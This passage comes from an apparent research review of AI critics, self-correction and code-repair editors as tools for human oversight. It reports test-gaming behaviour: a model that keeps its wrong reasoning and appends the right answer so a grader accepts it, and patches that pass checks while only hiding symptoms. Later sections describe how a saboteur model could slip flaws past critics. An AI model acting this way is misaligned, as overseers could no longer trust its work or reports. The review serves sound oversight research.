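| After imitating example critiques | 8.4% | 3.8% | 38% |
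| After reinforcement learning | 11.8% | 5.1% | 11% |
| After reinforcement learning, five rounds of revision | 16.2% | 10.0% | 11% |
| GPT-4o, untrained for this task | 10.7% | 5.3% | 26% |

Reinforcement learning doubled the critic's fix rate and halved its breakage rate. GPT-4o's critiques led to about as many fixes as the trained critic's, but more than twice as many breakages. Even the trained critic was useful mainly because nearly all the drafts were wrong. At its single-round rates, it would lower the pass rate if more than about 32% of the drafts were correct. But on an easier set, where 78% of drafts were correct, the breakage rate was only 1.8% and revision still helped slightly.

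The trained critic also helped GPT-4o, a stronger author. GPT-4o solved 20.6% of the CodeContests problems alone, 23.0% after one critique and 25.5% after five. The gain came from the training, since critiques from the same model before training lowered GPT-4o's score to 20.2%. The evidence from the other two test sets is weaker. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o scored 32.3% alone, 33.4% with the trained critic and 35.4% with the untrained one. On the easier set, its score barely changed. The critic and GPT-4o had similar ability on both of those sets, so the critic was clearly weaker than the author only on CodeContests.

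Programs revised on the trained critic's advice were less similar to the original drafts than programs revised after self-criticism (0.31 versus 0.48 on average), and larger rewrites give an overseer more to read even when they are correct. On LiveCodeBench, programs revised on the trained critic's advice also exceeded the time limit more often than the original drafts did (16.6% versus 10.5% of cases).

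*ProCrit* (2026) uses a similar reward outside programming, training a critic to help detect sarcasm in posts that combine text and images. A frozen model revises its analysis using the critic's feedback, and feedback that produces no visible improvement counts as neutral. A separate part of the reward compares the critic's score for the draft with the right answer, so the critic also earns reward for recognising sound drafts.

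### Training a model to correct itself

Kumar and colleagues used a method called SCoRe to train one model to both answer problems and correct its own answers. The model answers a problem, gets a prompt about a possible error, and answers again. It gets no hint about whether the first answer was right. During training, a program compares both answers with the known solution.

The team first tried simpler methods on competition mathematics with Gemini 1.5 Flash. One method trained the model on its own successful corrections, and another trained it on its wrong answers paired with right ones. They also tried adding examples in which both answers were right, to teach the model not to change correct answers. The last two columns of the table give the share of wrong first answers that the model corrected and the share of right first answers that it made wrong, both calculated from the published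 numbers.

| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Implied fix rate | Implied breakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| Successful corrections and right answers repeated | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| Wrong–right pairs and right answers repeated | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
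| SCoRe | about 60% | about 64% | 14.5% | about 2% |

The model trained only on successful corrections changed a third of its right answers to wrong ones. When the team added examples in which the first answer was already right, the model stopped correcting anything. A model can easily learn to repeat its first answer, because it can score well on both answers by making the first as good as possible and then copying it.

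SCoRe prevents this in two stages. In the first stage, the reward depends on the second answer, and a penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model. The model can't raise its score by improving the first answer and repeating it, so it has to learn to make useful changes. In the second stage, the reward counts both answers, with a bonus for correcting a wrong answer and an extra penalty for making a right answer wrong. Repeating the first answer earns no bonus.

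A bonus for progress could also train the model to start with a wrong answer and then correct it, as the earlier analysis of rewards showed. To counter this, the second stage also rewards correct first answers and penalizes drift from a fixed reference model. This seems to have worked, since first answers became more accurate during training.

Kumar and colleagues report a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction. Revising lowered the model's score by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 afterwards. About 14.4 points of the improvement came from making fewer correct answers wrong, and only about 1.2 came from fixing more wrong answers. The model mainly learned when to leave its answer alone. That is valuable in an editor, but it is little evidence that the model can find subtle flaws, and a model that checks its own work is likely to miss the same flaws again.

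### Weak critics and strong revisers

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) present weak criticism as a form of scalable oversight. They argue that a supervisor who cannot solve or grade a task may still give useful direction, for example by pointing out a missing condition or a boundary case to check.

The first experiment involves no training. A strong model answers, a weak model criticises the answer, and the strong model revises it. Two of the three tests were GPQA Diamond, which consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and IFEval, which consists of requests with instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. For both, the strong model was the 14B Phi-4 and the critic was a 3.8B model from the same family. The third test used 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, with Qwen3-8B as the strong model and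 Qwen3-1.7B as the critic.

The only large gain in single-try accuracy was on IFEval, where it rose from 61.61% to 72.11%. Accuracy rose from 50.51% to 51.99% on GPQA Diamond, or about three more questions out of 198, and from 71.67% to 75.00% on AIME, or two more problems out of 60.

Jin and colleagues also report results for up to sixteen tries, using a measure called pass@*k*. It is the share of problems for which at least one of *k* tries is right, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If each try succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others, then

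pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*.

Pass@16 counts a question as solved if any of sixteen answers is right, so a model that is right only 10% of the time on each question would score 81%. On four-option questions like those in GPQA Diamond, random guessing would score 99%. A higher pass@16 there may therefore mean only that the critiques made the answers more varied. An overseer also has to pick one of the sixteen answers without knowing which is right, so pass@1 is usually more relevant.

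To test how much a critique's content matters, the team reused selected critiques across several drafts. If such cases existed, they picked a "best" critique that had turned a wrong answer right and a "worst" critique that had turned a right answer wrong.

| Test and measure | Author alone | Weak critic | "Best" critique | "Worst" critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, pass@1 | 50.51% | 51.99% | 51.52% | 51.52% |
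| GPQA Diamond, pass@16 | 83.84% | 90.40% | 92.42% | 83.33% |
| IFEval, pass@1 | 61.61% | 72.11% | 73.81% | 68.29% |
| IFEval, pass@16 | 77.82% | 90.76% | 90.94% | 87.99% |

Even the worst critiques raised single-try accuracy on IFEval by 6.7 points, to 68.29%, compared with a gain of 10.5 points from ordinary critiques. Much of the improvement may therefore come simply from asking the model to revise. Rereading a list of instructions is often enough to notice that an answer broke one of them. Bai and colleagues' finding about skipping the critique in Constitutional AI is consistent with this.

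The single-attempt comparison is also less informative than it looks, because the paper says the team chose each reused critique from the first *k* attempts. With one attempt there is only one critique to choose, so the "best" and "worst" should be the same, and the difference between 73.81% and 68.29% may be chance. With sixteen attempts, the worst critiques still kept about 10 of the 13 points gained on IFEval, but they eliminated the gain on GPQA Diamond.

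The experiment has no condition in which the strong model revises without any critique. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) compared revision with and without an explicit critique, using models that criticise their own answers. Adding the critique helped in most settings, and raised one 1.5B model's score on a mathematics test from 55.6% to 58.0%. Some revisions corrected wrong answers and others spoiled right ones, but a majority vote over several revised answers reduced the damage. Unlike pass@16, a vote gives the overseer one answer without an answer key.

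A model that revises answers also needs to resist bad criticism. *ReCrit* (2026) trains a model to do this on science questions by giving it opposing, neutral or supportive feedback, chosen at random, before it answers again. The reward depends on both answers, so a model that abandons a right answer gets a different score from one that was wrong both times.

Jin and colleagues then used critiques to train the strong model, with a method called on-policy critique distillation (OPCD). For each question, the strong model writes eight answers, the weak critic, whose weights stay fixed, comments on each, and the strong model revises them. A filter keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful. The strong model then trains without the critique, learning to match the next-word predictions of a frozen copy of itself that is given the critique.

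On IFEval, Phi-4's average accuracy rose from 61.60% to a best of 68.74%. On 121 GPQA questions kept out of training, a 4B model's accuracy rose from 38.22% to a best of 42.67%, then fell to 39.26% by the last round. The team picked the best scores from repeated checks on the same test questions, so these scores probably overstate the gain, especially on GPQA.

The filter is the main problem for oversight because it selects critiques for training by using known correct answers, which an overseer usually lacks. Its outcome check also doesn't test whether the draft was wrong, so a critique can pass that check when the strong model only repeats a right answer. After training, the strong model writes better answers but works alone, so the overseer has no edits to inspect.

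### Corrections that stay close to the draft

In *Projected Distillation*, Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues (2026) studied small edits because models may learn more from them, not because people can review them more easily. They used problems that an author model had failed in all sixteen attempts. A frozen editor made the smallest change it could to turn each new failed attempt into a correct one.

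In one problem, people throw coins into a pond and someone takes a quarter back out. The author added up the coins correctly but gave the total, 225 cents, as its answer. The editor kept every line of the calculation and inserted one more, subtracting 25 to reach 200.

The author model then trained to prefer the editor's corrected passages to its own mistakes, comparing only the words that changed. It also trained on any correct answers it had reached without the editor's help. In the next round, the editor corrected new attempts from the updated author model.

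Deshmukh and colleagues tested whether edit size mattered by training copies of Qwen3-8B on accurate corrections that rewrote different amounts of the draft. Edit size is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) removed plus the number added.

| Correction | Average edit size | Accuracy on previously failed problems | Accuracy on other problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest edit | 276 tokens | 56.0% | 91.6% |
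| Larger rewrite | 879 tokens | 30.1% | 84.7% |
| Largest rewrite | 1,061 tokens | 25.4% | 80.7% |
| Reference solution, ignoring the draft | 926 tokens | 48.9% | 74.4% |

The author scored about 95.5% on the other problems before training, so it learned the most new problems and lost the least existing ability when trained on the smallest edits. A theoretical result in the paper helps explain why. If each edited token can shift the quality of later choices by at most η, the bound on how far the trained author falls short of the best possible one includes the term η · *m* · *H*, where *m* is the average edit size and *H* is the maximum length of an answer. This term grows in proportion to *H* when edits stay small, but with the square of *H* when corrections replace the whole answer, because *m* then grows with *H*.

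Training also worked better when the corrections were regularly updated. Across several test sets, author models trained on updated corrections reached 37% accuracy on the problems they had failed, while those trained on one fixed collection levelled off near 20% and lost about 40% of their accuracy on other problems. This matches Kumar and colleagues' result with fixed first attempts.

Making small, correct edits turned out to require a strong model. Given the right answers, Claude Opus 4.8 corrected 97.5% of 1,844 failed attempts at hard competition problems. Qwen3-32B, also given the right answers, corrected only 9.2% of failed attempts at hard school-level problems. Two rounds of refining its own corrections raised that to 16.7% and reduced the average edit from 256 tokens to 130. The comparison isn't exact, because the problems differed and the Qwen corrections also had to pass a check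 of their reasoning.

When Qwen3-8B edited its own failed attempts, again with access to the correct answer, it tended to add a new derivation instead of repairing the old one. Unless the prompt told it to derive the answer, it left the wrong reasoning in place and put the right answer at the end. The automatic grader accepted the result, so an overseer who relied on that grader would count this as a successful repair.

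### How much a weaker model can help

A weaker model can help a stronger one, but the measured benefit is modest. In experiments with a clear difference in ability and objective scoring, the weaker model's help raised GPT-4o's score on hard programming problems by 2.4 points, or 4.8 after five rounds, and added about 3 points in the two mathematics experiments. The stronger model wrote the repairs in the programming and AIME experiments. The most reliable small repairs came from Claude Opus 4.8, which was much stronger than the model whose work it was repairing and had the correct answer. An overseer can't assume that a weak but trusted model will repair answers as well as a weak critic paired with a strong reviser.

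The models that wrote the answers in these experiments also had no reason to hide their mistakes. If an honest model learns that its discount function leaves out orders of exactly 100, it will try to correct the comparison. A saboteur could correct it too, but leave a second flaw in place or add one while revising. CTRL's critic trained only with a cooperative model, so its training didn't prepare it for sabotage.

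Most of the training also depended on known answers, whether as tests, answer keys or solutions shown to the editor. That would be acceptable if the skill carried over to work that nobody can grade. There is some evidence that it carries over between subjects. After training only on code, Xie and colleagues' critic picked the better of two GPT-4o answers 64.3% of the time on a mix of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding questions, where guessing would score 50%. But those questions had known answers too. Aligner and Stream Aligner did not need answer keys on general questions because they relied on comparisons between answers, but a judge comparing two answers can easily miss a flaw that both share.

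## Experiments in which critiques help people find flaws

When no test or answer key can show whether an answer is right, a person has to judge it and may miss flaws that a model could point out. In two projects, first with summaries and then with code, OpenAI tested whether a model's critiques help people find flaws. Both projects gave people critiques rather than edits, so they are only indirect evidence about models that edit answers.

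### Critiques of summaries

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) used summaries that answer a question about a text, such as what a story's setting is. Paid labellers wrote summaries, criticised them, judged critiques and rewrote summaries to remove flaws. The team trained language models to imitate all of this work, so that a single model could write, criticise and revise summaries.

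In the main experiment, labellers listed every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others saw eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, change or ignore. The summaries came from the model, from people trying to write good ones, and from people who deliberately put in a severe flaw and tried to hide it. These misleading summaries might contradict something that the text only implies, or leave out a detail that readers easily overlook.

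Labellers found about 50% more flaws with critiques than without, in about the same time. They found fault with 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% when they worked alone. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but the number of serious ones rose too.

Some of the additional flaws that labellers report with critiques may not be real, because a labeller may adopt a critique that is wrong. The people who wrote the misleading summaries therefore described the flaw they had intended. Labellers found that flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with critiques. The same writers judged that 73% of the flaws reported without critiques were real, and 71% of those reported with them. Valid reports rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that mistaken reports also rose, from roughly 0.23 to 0.39.

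People can judge such a summary in about ten minutes without help. The experiment therefore shows that critiques direct a reader's attention, but not that they let people judge work they couldn't judge alone. An earlier version, in which labellers chose the better of two summaries, gave weaker results. Critiques written by people improved the labellers' accuracy, but the gains from the model's critiques were too small to distinguish from noise.

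Larger models wrote better summaries, and their remaining flaws were harder to criticise. Labellers found no flaws in under 15% of the weakest models' summaries, compared with over 30% of the best models'. But the models' ability to criticise their own summaries improved even faster with size, so a larger share of the larger models' flawed summaries received a helpful critique. Results on four artificial tasks, including addition and alphabetical sorting, were less clear, and Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to treat the trend as fundamental.

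### Revising with and without a critique

Saunders and colleagues also tested how well their models could revise summaries. In direct revision, the model saw only the question and the summary, and tried to write a better one. In revision with a critique, it first wrote a critique of the summary and then revised the summary to address it. The model then chose between the revision and the original by estimating whether each contained a flaw, so it could keep the original if it was already good.

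Small models gained almost nothing from revising their summaries, either directly or with a critique. When they had to use their revisions, revising with a critique did especially badly. Large models improved their summaries both ways, but revising with a critique worked better than direct revision only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful.

Writing several critiques takes extra computation, which the model could spend on revisions instead. When it wrote eight direct revisions and kept the one it considered least likely to contain a flaw, this worked at least as well as revising with the best of eight critiques, and possibly better. Like Bai and colleagues' finding about skipping the critique, this suggests that an editor can improve an answer without first stating what is wrong. The critique may still be useful to the person who reads the edit.

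### Recognising a flaw and putting it into words

A model may be able to tell that an answer is bad without being able to explain why. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues took pairs of answers to the same question and compared three quantities:

- *G*, the average quality of the answers the model generates.
- *D*, the average quality when the model picks the answer that it considers less likely to contain a flaw.
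- *C*, the average quality when a person picks the answer whose critique reveals the less serious flaw.

If *D* is greater than *C*, the model can recognise some bad answers but can't produce a critique that exposes them. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) describes the flaws in these answers as problems that models "can't or don't articulate". On summaries, *D* was greater than *C*, and the gap stayed about the same as models grew.

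*D* was also greater than *C* on a logic puzzle, but *C* was greater on addition and reading questions, probably because a perfect checker had verified each critique on those two tasks. The gap on summaries may overstate what the model understood. For example, it might have recognised a careless labeller's style and marked the summary down without noticing any particular flaw.

The gap between *D* and *C* could affect an editor in several ways. Suppose a model can tell that the shop's discount function is wrong but can't say why. It might still fix the function by replacing `>` with `>=`, since that doesn't require describing the mistake, but the owner would have no explanation. It might instead rewrite the whole function, making the important change hard to spot, or leave the function alone. Saunders and colleagues didn't measure revisions on the same scale as *D* and *C*, so their results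 don't show how much of what a model recognises would reach a person through its edits.

### CriticGPT

Two years later, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic based on GPT-4 to review code that ChatGPT had written. Contractors created training examples by inserting subtle bugs into the code. One function was supposed to return *n* separate empty lists. A contractor changed the code to use `[[]] * n`, which makes *n* references to a single list, so adding an item to one adds it to all of them.

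The contractor then described the bug as if they had caught it in code review. They also ran an existing critic on the altered code and checked that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The team didn't strictly enforce this rule, but the rule made the bugs noticeably subtler.

Next, the contractors compared four critiques of the altered code: three from models and their own description of the bug. They rated whether each critique included the known bug, missed any other serious problem, or contained nitpicks or invented problems, and then gave it an overall rating. A reward model learned to predict the overall ratings, and reinforcement learning trained the critic, CriticGPT, to score well with that reward model. The known bugs mattered because they gave the raters something definite to look for. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse.

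For comparison, other contractors reviewed the same programs unaided. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about fifty minutes on each program and could run the code. CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs, and raters preferred its critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time. On natural bugs, which an earlier reviewer had already found in ChatGPT's code, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time. Training mattered as well as size, since McAleese and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pretraining computation to match CriticGPT on inserted bugs.

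CriticGPT's critiques included invented or trivial problems much more often than people's did, though less often than ChatGPT's. When contractors started from a CriticGPT critique, they often deleted comments but seldom added any. The resulting reviews were more complete than those of people working alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's own. They had fewer false or trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, so the contractors helped mainly by removing bad comments.

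The team also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, people reviewed the answer again, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second reviewer gave answers rated "flawless" a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. The comparison probably overstates how much the critiques helped, since people rechecked only the answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

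Critiques gave no significant help on hard competition problems. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs was correct, without running them. The team had sampled many solutions per problem to find pairs difficult enough to test people, but the critic got only one attempt at each program. This resembles a case in which the model writing the answers has far more computation than its checker.

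### Finding more flaws and raising more false alarms

McAleese and colleagues found that critics that invent problems more often also catch more real bugs. A longer list is more likely to include any given bug, and also more likely to include something false. Two measures describe this trade-off:

precision = real flaws reported / all flaws reported

recall = real flaws reported / all real flaws

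Suppose a critic reports three problems in the original discount function, and only the one about orders of exactly 100 is real. The critic's recall is 100% because it found the function's only flaw, but its precision is only 33%.

CriticGPT has a setting that controls the balance. It generates 28 candidate critiques and keeps the one with the highest value of

*r* + λ · *n*,

where *r* is the reward model's score and *n* is the number of passages that the critique objects to. A larger λ favours longer critiques, with higher recall and more false claims. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance would be best for training. People working with CriticGPT achieved a better combination of the two than CriticGPT did at any setting. For the code reviewer it later put into daily use, OpenAI favoured precision.

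Precision also depends on how common flaws are. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) asked six current models to review short Python and Java programs. The models gave only a verdict in one condition and also had to explain and fix any flaw in the other. With corrected labels, they wrongly rejected 3.7% of sound programs when giving only a verdict and 5.9% when also explaining and fixing. They wrongly accepted 1.0% and 0.8% of flawed programs, respectively. The table shows what these rates would mean for 1,000 programs.

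| Flawed programs | Type of review | Flawed programs rejected | Sound programs rejected | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Verdict only | 99 | 33 | 75% |
| 100 | Explanation and fix | 99 | 53 | 65% |
| 10 | Verdict only | 10 | 37 | 21% |
| 10 | Explanation and fix | 10 | 58 | 15% |

A reviewer whose reported flaws are mostly real in a test full of planted flaws can still raise mostly false alarms on work that is usually sound. A person who keeps checking false alarms may stop reading carefully before a real flaw comes up.

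Some apparent false alarms identify real bugs, though. Before Farrag corrected the labels, the measured rates of wrongly rejected programs were 10.6% and 16.0%. Much of the difference between these and the corrected rates came from programs that had passed an earlier check of the labels but contained bugs. In one group of 39 such programs, at least one reviewer had identified the actual bug in 29 of them.

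### Naming the right flaw

A critic can correctly reject an answer for the wrong reason. To test for this, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) assembled *FindTheFlaws*, five collections of long answers, most with expert notes on where they go wrong. The answers cover medicine, mathematics, science, coding, law and Lojban, an artificial language with strict grammar. Some of the errors are mistakes that language models made, and experts or models planted the others.

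Models had to decide whether each answer was sound and, if not, name the error. Another model judged whether the named error matched the expert's. The first task is measured by F1 score, which combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), here for identifying sound answers. Since a model can get a respectable F1 score by calling every answer sound, the table includes the score for doing so.

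| Material | Telling sound from flawed, best model (F1) | Calling everything sound (F1) | Naming the error, best model | Naming the error, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.94 | 0.44 | 80% | 34% (one clinician) |
| Difficult science questions | 0.80 | 0.67 | 69% | 79% (a model shown a correct solution) |
| Surgery, sentence by sentence | 0.94 | 0.81 | 82% | 85% (three clinicians) |
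| Lojban, sentence by sentence | 0.90 | 0.55 | 87% | 87% (one expert) |
| Arguments about whether code works | 0.97 | 0.51 | 77% | 60% (human experts) |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict for the wrong reason | – | – | 40% | 26% (human experts) |

GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling sound science answers from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the error. This matters because a model editing an answer it has rejected for the wrong reason may change the wrong line and leave the flaw in place. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably score higher.

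The last row shows the hardest case for an overseer who relies on explanations. These arguments contain the correct verdict on whether a program works but misidentify its flaw. Even the best model found the mistake in the argument only 40% of the time. Human experts did worse, but they also disagreed with one another, so some of these cases may be ambiguous.

### People working with newer models

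Recent experiments show that people have trouble improving on a model that is usually right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult two-choice questions on law, medicine and Lojban. The participants knew that the model helping them was usually but not always right. They answered 55% of the questions correctly on their own and 71% after talking to the model. The model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time.

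Half of the participants also read arguments from the model for both answers. The arguments didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they helped when the model was wrong. In a second experiment, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were incorrect. An edit may have a similar effect, because it presents one alternative without arguments for the original.

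In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had people and a model check factual claims in AI-written answers. The model on its own was right 87.7% of the time. Using people's majority verdict only where the model had low confidence raised accuracy to 89.3%.

Raters reached 91.3% accuracy when they could see the search results and quotations that the model had found. When they also saw the model's verdict and confidence, they relied on it too much. As the raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the forms of help that pointed most strongly to an answer began to lower their accuracy.

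People may also notice a problem without acting on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos after errors had been planted in some of the ratings. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings. They changed their own ratings in 21% of the cases with planted errors, only slightly more often than when the AI rating was correct (17%).

Current models are much better at reviewing on their own. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. The best human reviewer's points were correct 92.3% of the time, 6 to 10 percentage points more often than the AI reviewers' points. But the AI reviewers raised more significant issues, and 60.0% of GPT-5.2's points were good in every respect, compared with 48.2% of the best human reviewer's.

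Different models also catch different flaws. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, while all the systems together found 93. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which would also accumulate with more reviewers.

The best models now find nearly every flaw planted in short programs, but they still miss many in work that is longer and harder to check. Human reviewers help most by removing false complaints and judging the cases where a model is unsure.

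### A critique or an edit

One of CriticGPT's critiques shows how the two kinds of help differ. A program was supposed to open files only inside a folder called `/safedir`. It checked whether the file's path started with that name, so it would also open files in a folder called `/safedir_old`. CriticGPT pointed out the problem with similar names and warned about symbolic links, which are shortcuts that can lead out of the folder. It also suggested a safer comparison. With shortened variable names, an editor that made that change would produce this:

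```
-  if not path.startswith(safe_dir):
+  if os.path.commonpath([path, safe_dir]) != safe_dir:
```

A reader who doesn't know about the danger might think these lines do the same thing and reject the edit as needless. The reader can check the critique's claim by trying to open a file in `/safedir_old`. The critique also shows that the edit is incomplete, because the new line compares only the text of the paths and a symbolic link could still lead outside the folder. Without the critique, the reader would have no reason to look for that second problem.

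An edit gives the reader two versions to run, as in the discount example. But a reader who doesn't know which inputs matter may test them only on ordinary file names, where both versions behave the same.

Saunders and colleagues argue that people can more easily give training feedback by judging critiques than by rewriting a model's answers, because recognising a valid objection is easier than producing a better answer. This argument applies less directly to a model that edits answers, because people only have to judge its edits. Still, confirming one stated flaw can be easier than confirming that a revised answer is better overall.

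Farrag's experiment allows a partial comparison between locating flaws and repairing them, and models were more reliable at locating them. When models correctly rejected a flawed program, their explanations identified the planted defect 99.5% of the time, as judged by other models, while their fixes passed the tests 93.1% of the time, or 85.1% on the two most thorough test collections.

When the models wrongly rejected a sound program, about 29% of their fixes failed the tests or didn't run, so applying every fix automatically would break about 1.7% of the sound programs. A mistaken explanation, by contrast, does no damage unless someone acts on it. But with the uncorrected labels, asking for an explanation raised the share of sound programs rejected from 10.6% to 14.0%, and asking for a fix as well raised it to 16.0%.

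In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 125 students and professionals to choose between two AI-written repairs for each of four security flaws. They valued correctness but also favoured repairs that clearly showed how the flaw had been fixed and kept the program's existing behaviour. Some changed their minds after being told, falsely, that a person had written the other repair. The study therefore measures what persuades reviewers, which may differ from what is correct.

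No published experiment appears to have given one group of people critiques of a set of answers and another group edits to the same answers. Such an experiment could measure how many real flaws each group found, how many bad changes each accepted and how long each took.

### What planted flaws can show about sabotage

Planting flaws lets testers measure recall without first finding every error themselves. Planted flaws can also imitate some of what a saboteur would do. The people who wrote misleading summaries tried to deceive readers, and the contractors who tested CriticGPT looked for bugs that an existing critic would miss. The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition to find and repair software flaws, planted them in much larger programs.

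Planted flaws can be harder or easier to find than natural ones. The bugs inserted in McAleese and colleagues' study were more severe than the natural ones and harder for people to catch. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a language model inserted contradictions into research papers, and human raters found that 34% of a sample of 50 didn't fit the surrounding text. A reviewer could notice the mismatch without understanding the error, but a careful saboteur would make the error fit the text.

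Having contractors insert the bugs also limits which flaws appear. Contractors had to describe each bug they inserted, so CriticGPT's training favoured bugs that a person could explain briefly. The code samples were short, and McAleese and colleagues didn't test flaws spread across many lines. They also found that CriticGPT learned to ignore many kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. A saboteur that knew how the developer had trained the critic could choose one of those kinds of error.

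Omissions may be especially hard to catch. In Litvak's test, all seven errors that every system missed were deletions. A critic or editor can examine a suspicious sentence, but noticing a missing safeguard requires knowing that it should be there.

A developer learns more when an editor fails a planted-flaw test than when it passes. If the editor misses flaws that ordinary contractors planted, the developer has good reason to doubt that it would stop a capable saboteur, whereas catching them all shows only that it can handle those kinds of flaw.

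## Tests in which planted software flaws must be repaired

The largest test so far in which AI systems had to repair planted flaws is the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, held in August 2025. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the competition with a sister agency for health research. The competing systems had to find and repair flaws in real software with up to millions of lines of code. The contractors who tested CriticGPT planted bugs in short programs, and the critic only had to describe them.

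### How the contest worked

Seven of the 42 teams reached the final. Each entered a fully automatic system that combined language models with conventional software-testing tools. The systems ran for about 143 hours, and each had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model credit to spend. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the contest in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, using the teams' code and the organisers' records.

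The scored tasks came from 24 open-source projects in C and Java, such as the network analyser Wireshark. The organisers planted 63 flaws, 40 in C and 23 in Java. They wrote most by hand, imitating past bugs, so that a model couldn't just recall a published fix. In 16 tasks the system had to search a whole program, and in the other 32 it had to check a recent change, much as an overseer might check new work from an author model.

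A system earned one or two points for an input that made a program crash or otherwise fail, and three to six for a patch (a set of code changes) that removed the flaw and kept the program working. Faster submissions earned more. The organisers tested each patch against the triggering inputs from all seven teams, so a patch that blocked only one way of triggering a flaw could fail on another team's input.

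Each system therefore had to prove that a flaw existed as well as repair it. An input that triggered the flaw confirmed that something was wrong, and the error report showed where the program had failed. This method would never find the shop's discount error, because charging a customer 100 instead of 90 doesn't crash the program.

### What the systems found and repaired

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. Published percentages differ because the organisers revised the total number of flaws. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* and an early Axios report used a total of 70, which gave 77% found and 61% repaired. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) uses the corrected total of 63, which gives 86% and 68%. One passage in it describes the 68% as a share of the flaws found, but it is a share of all 63; the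 systems repaired 80% of the flaws they found. At the semifinal a year earlier, the systems found 37% of the flaws and repaired 25%.

These totals count a flaw as repaired if any of the seven systems repaired it, so they overstate what an overseer could expect from a single editor. But they also understate the systems' abilities. Zhang and colleagues found that two of the leading systems stopped working partway through, and that simple agents given the triggering input could repair nine flaws that no contest system repaired.

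The systems also found 25 flaws that nobody had planted, and patched 12 of them. All seven teams released their code, but it depended on cloud infrastructure that no longer exists. In *OSS-CRS*, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) adapted the winning system, Atlantis, to run elsewhere, and it found ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects.

### Patches that pass the tests but are wrong

To find out how far automatic checks can be trusted, Zhang and colleagues gave the 63 planted flaws to two simpler agents. One was Claude Code, a general coding agent, and the other was MultiRetrieval, which specialises in security repairs. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and received the input that triggered each flaw, along with the error log. A patch passed the automatic checks if the program still built, that input no longer caused a failure, and the functional tests passed. Two reviewers then spent two person-weeks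 examining the patches that passed.

| Agent | Passed every automatic check | Rejected by reviewers | Sound repairs, out of 63 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (general) | 53 | 20 (38%) | 33 (52%) |
| MultiRetrieval (specialised) | 57 | 26 (46%) | 31 (49%) |

The specialised agent did better on the automatic checks but slightly worse after review. The differences are small, but an overseer who compares editors only by test results could choose the worse one.

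Some of the rejected patches suppressed a symptom and left its cause in place. For flaws that made a program run forever, a common mistake was to add a fixed limit on the number of repetitions. In a simplified example, a damaged file makes `next_page` return the same page again and again:

```
   while not at_end(page):
+      steps = steps + 1
+      if steps > 10000:
+          break
       page = next_page(page)
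```

The program now stops, so the triggering input no longer causes a failure. But `next_page` is still wrong, and the program will cut off any valid file with more than 10,000 pages.

Other patches were incomplete. In one case, a faulty memory function left behind a reference to memory that was no longer in use. The patch cleared the reference in one place that called the function but didn't repair the function itself, so other callers could still run into the problem.

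A patch can also remove the flaw but change what the program does. One patch to an image library stopped a crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures, because the colour conversion depends on neighbouring pixels. The functional tests didn't cover this. Some patches introduced new bugs. One deleted an instruction to release memory, so the program gradually used more memory than it needed.

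*Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) describes another kind of wrong repair, which changes the right line in roughly the right way but sets the wrong threshold. One example is the `> 99` repair of the shop's function, which would still pass a test on an order of exactly 100.

An editor trained only on automatic checks like these would get the same reward for a sound patch as for any of the rejected ones.

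### How accurate the teams' patches were

The contest systems' patch accuracy ranged from 23.3% to 100%. The table leaves out duplicate submissions, and the number of correct patches is calculated from the published accuracy.

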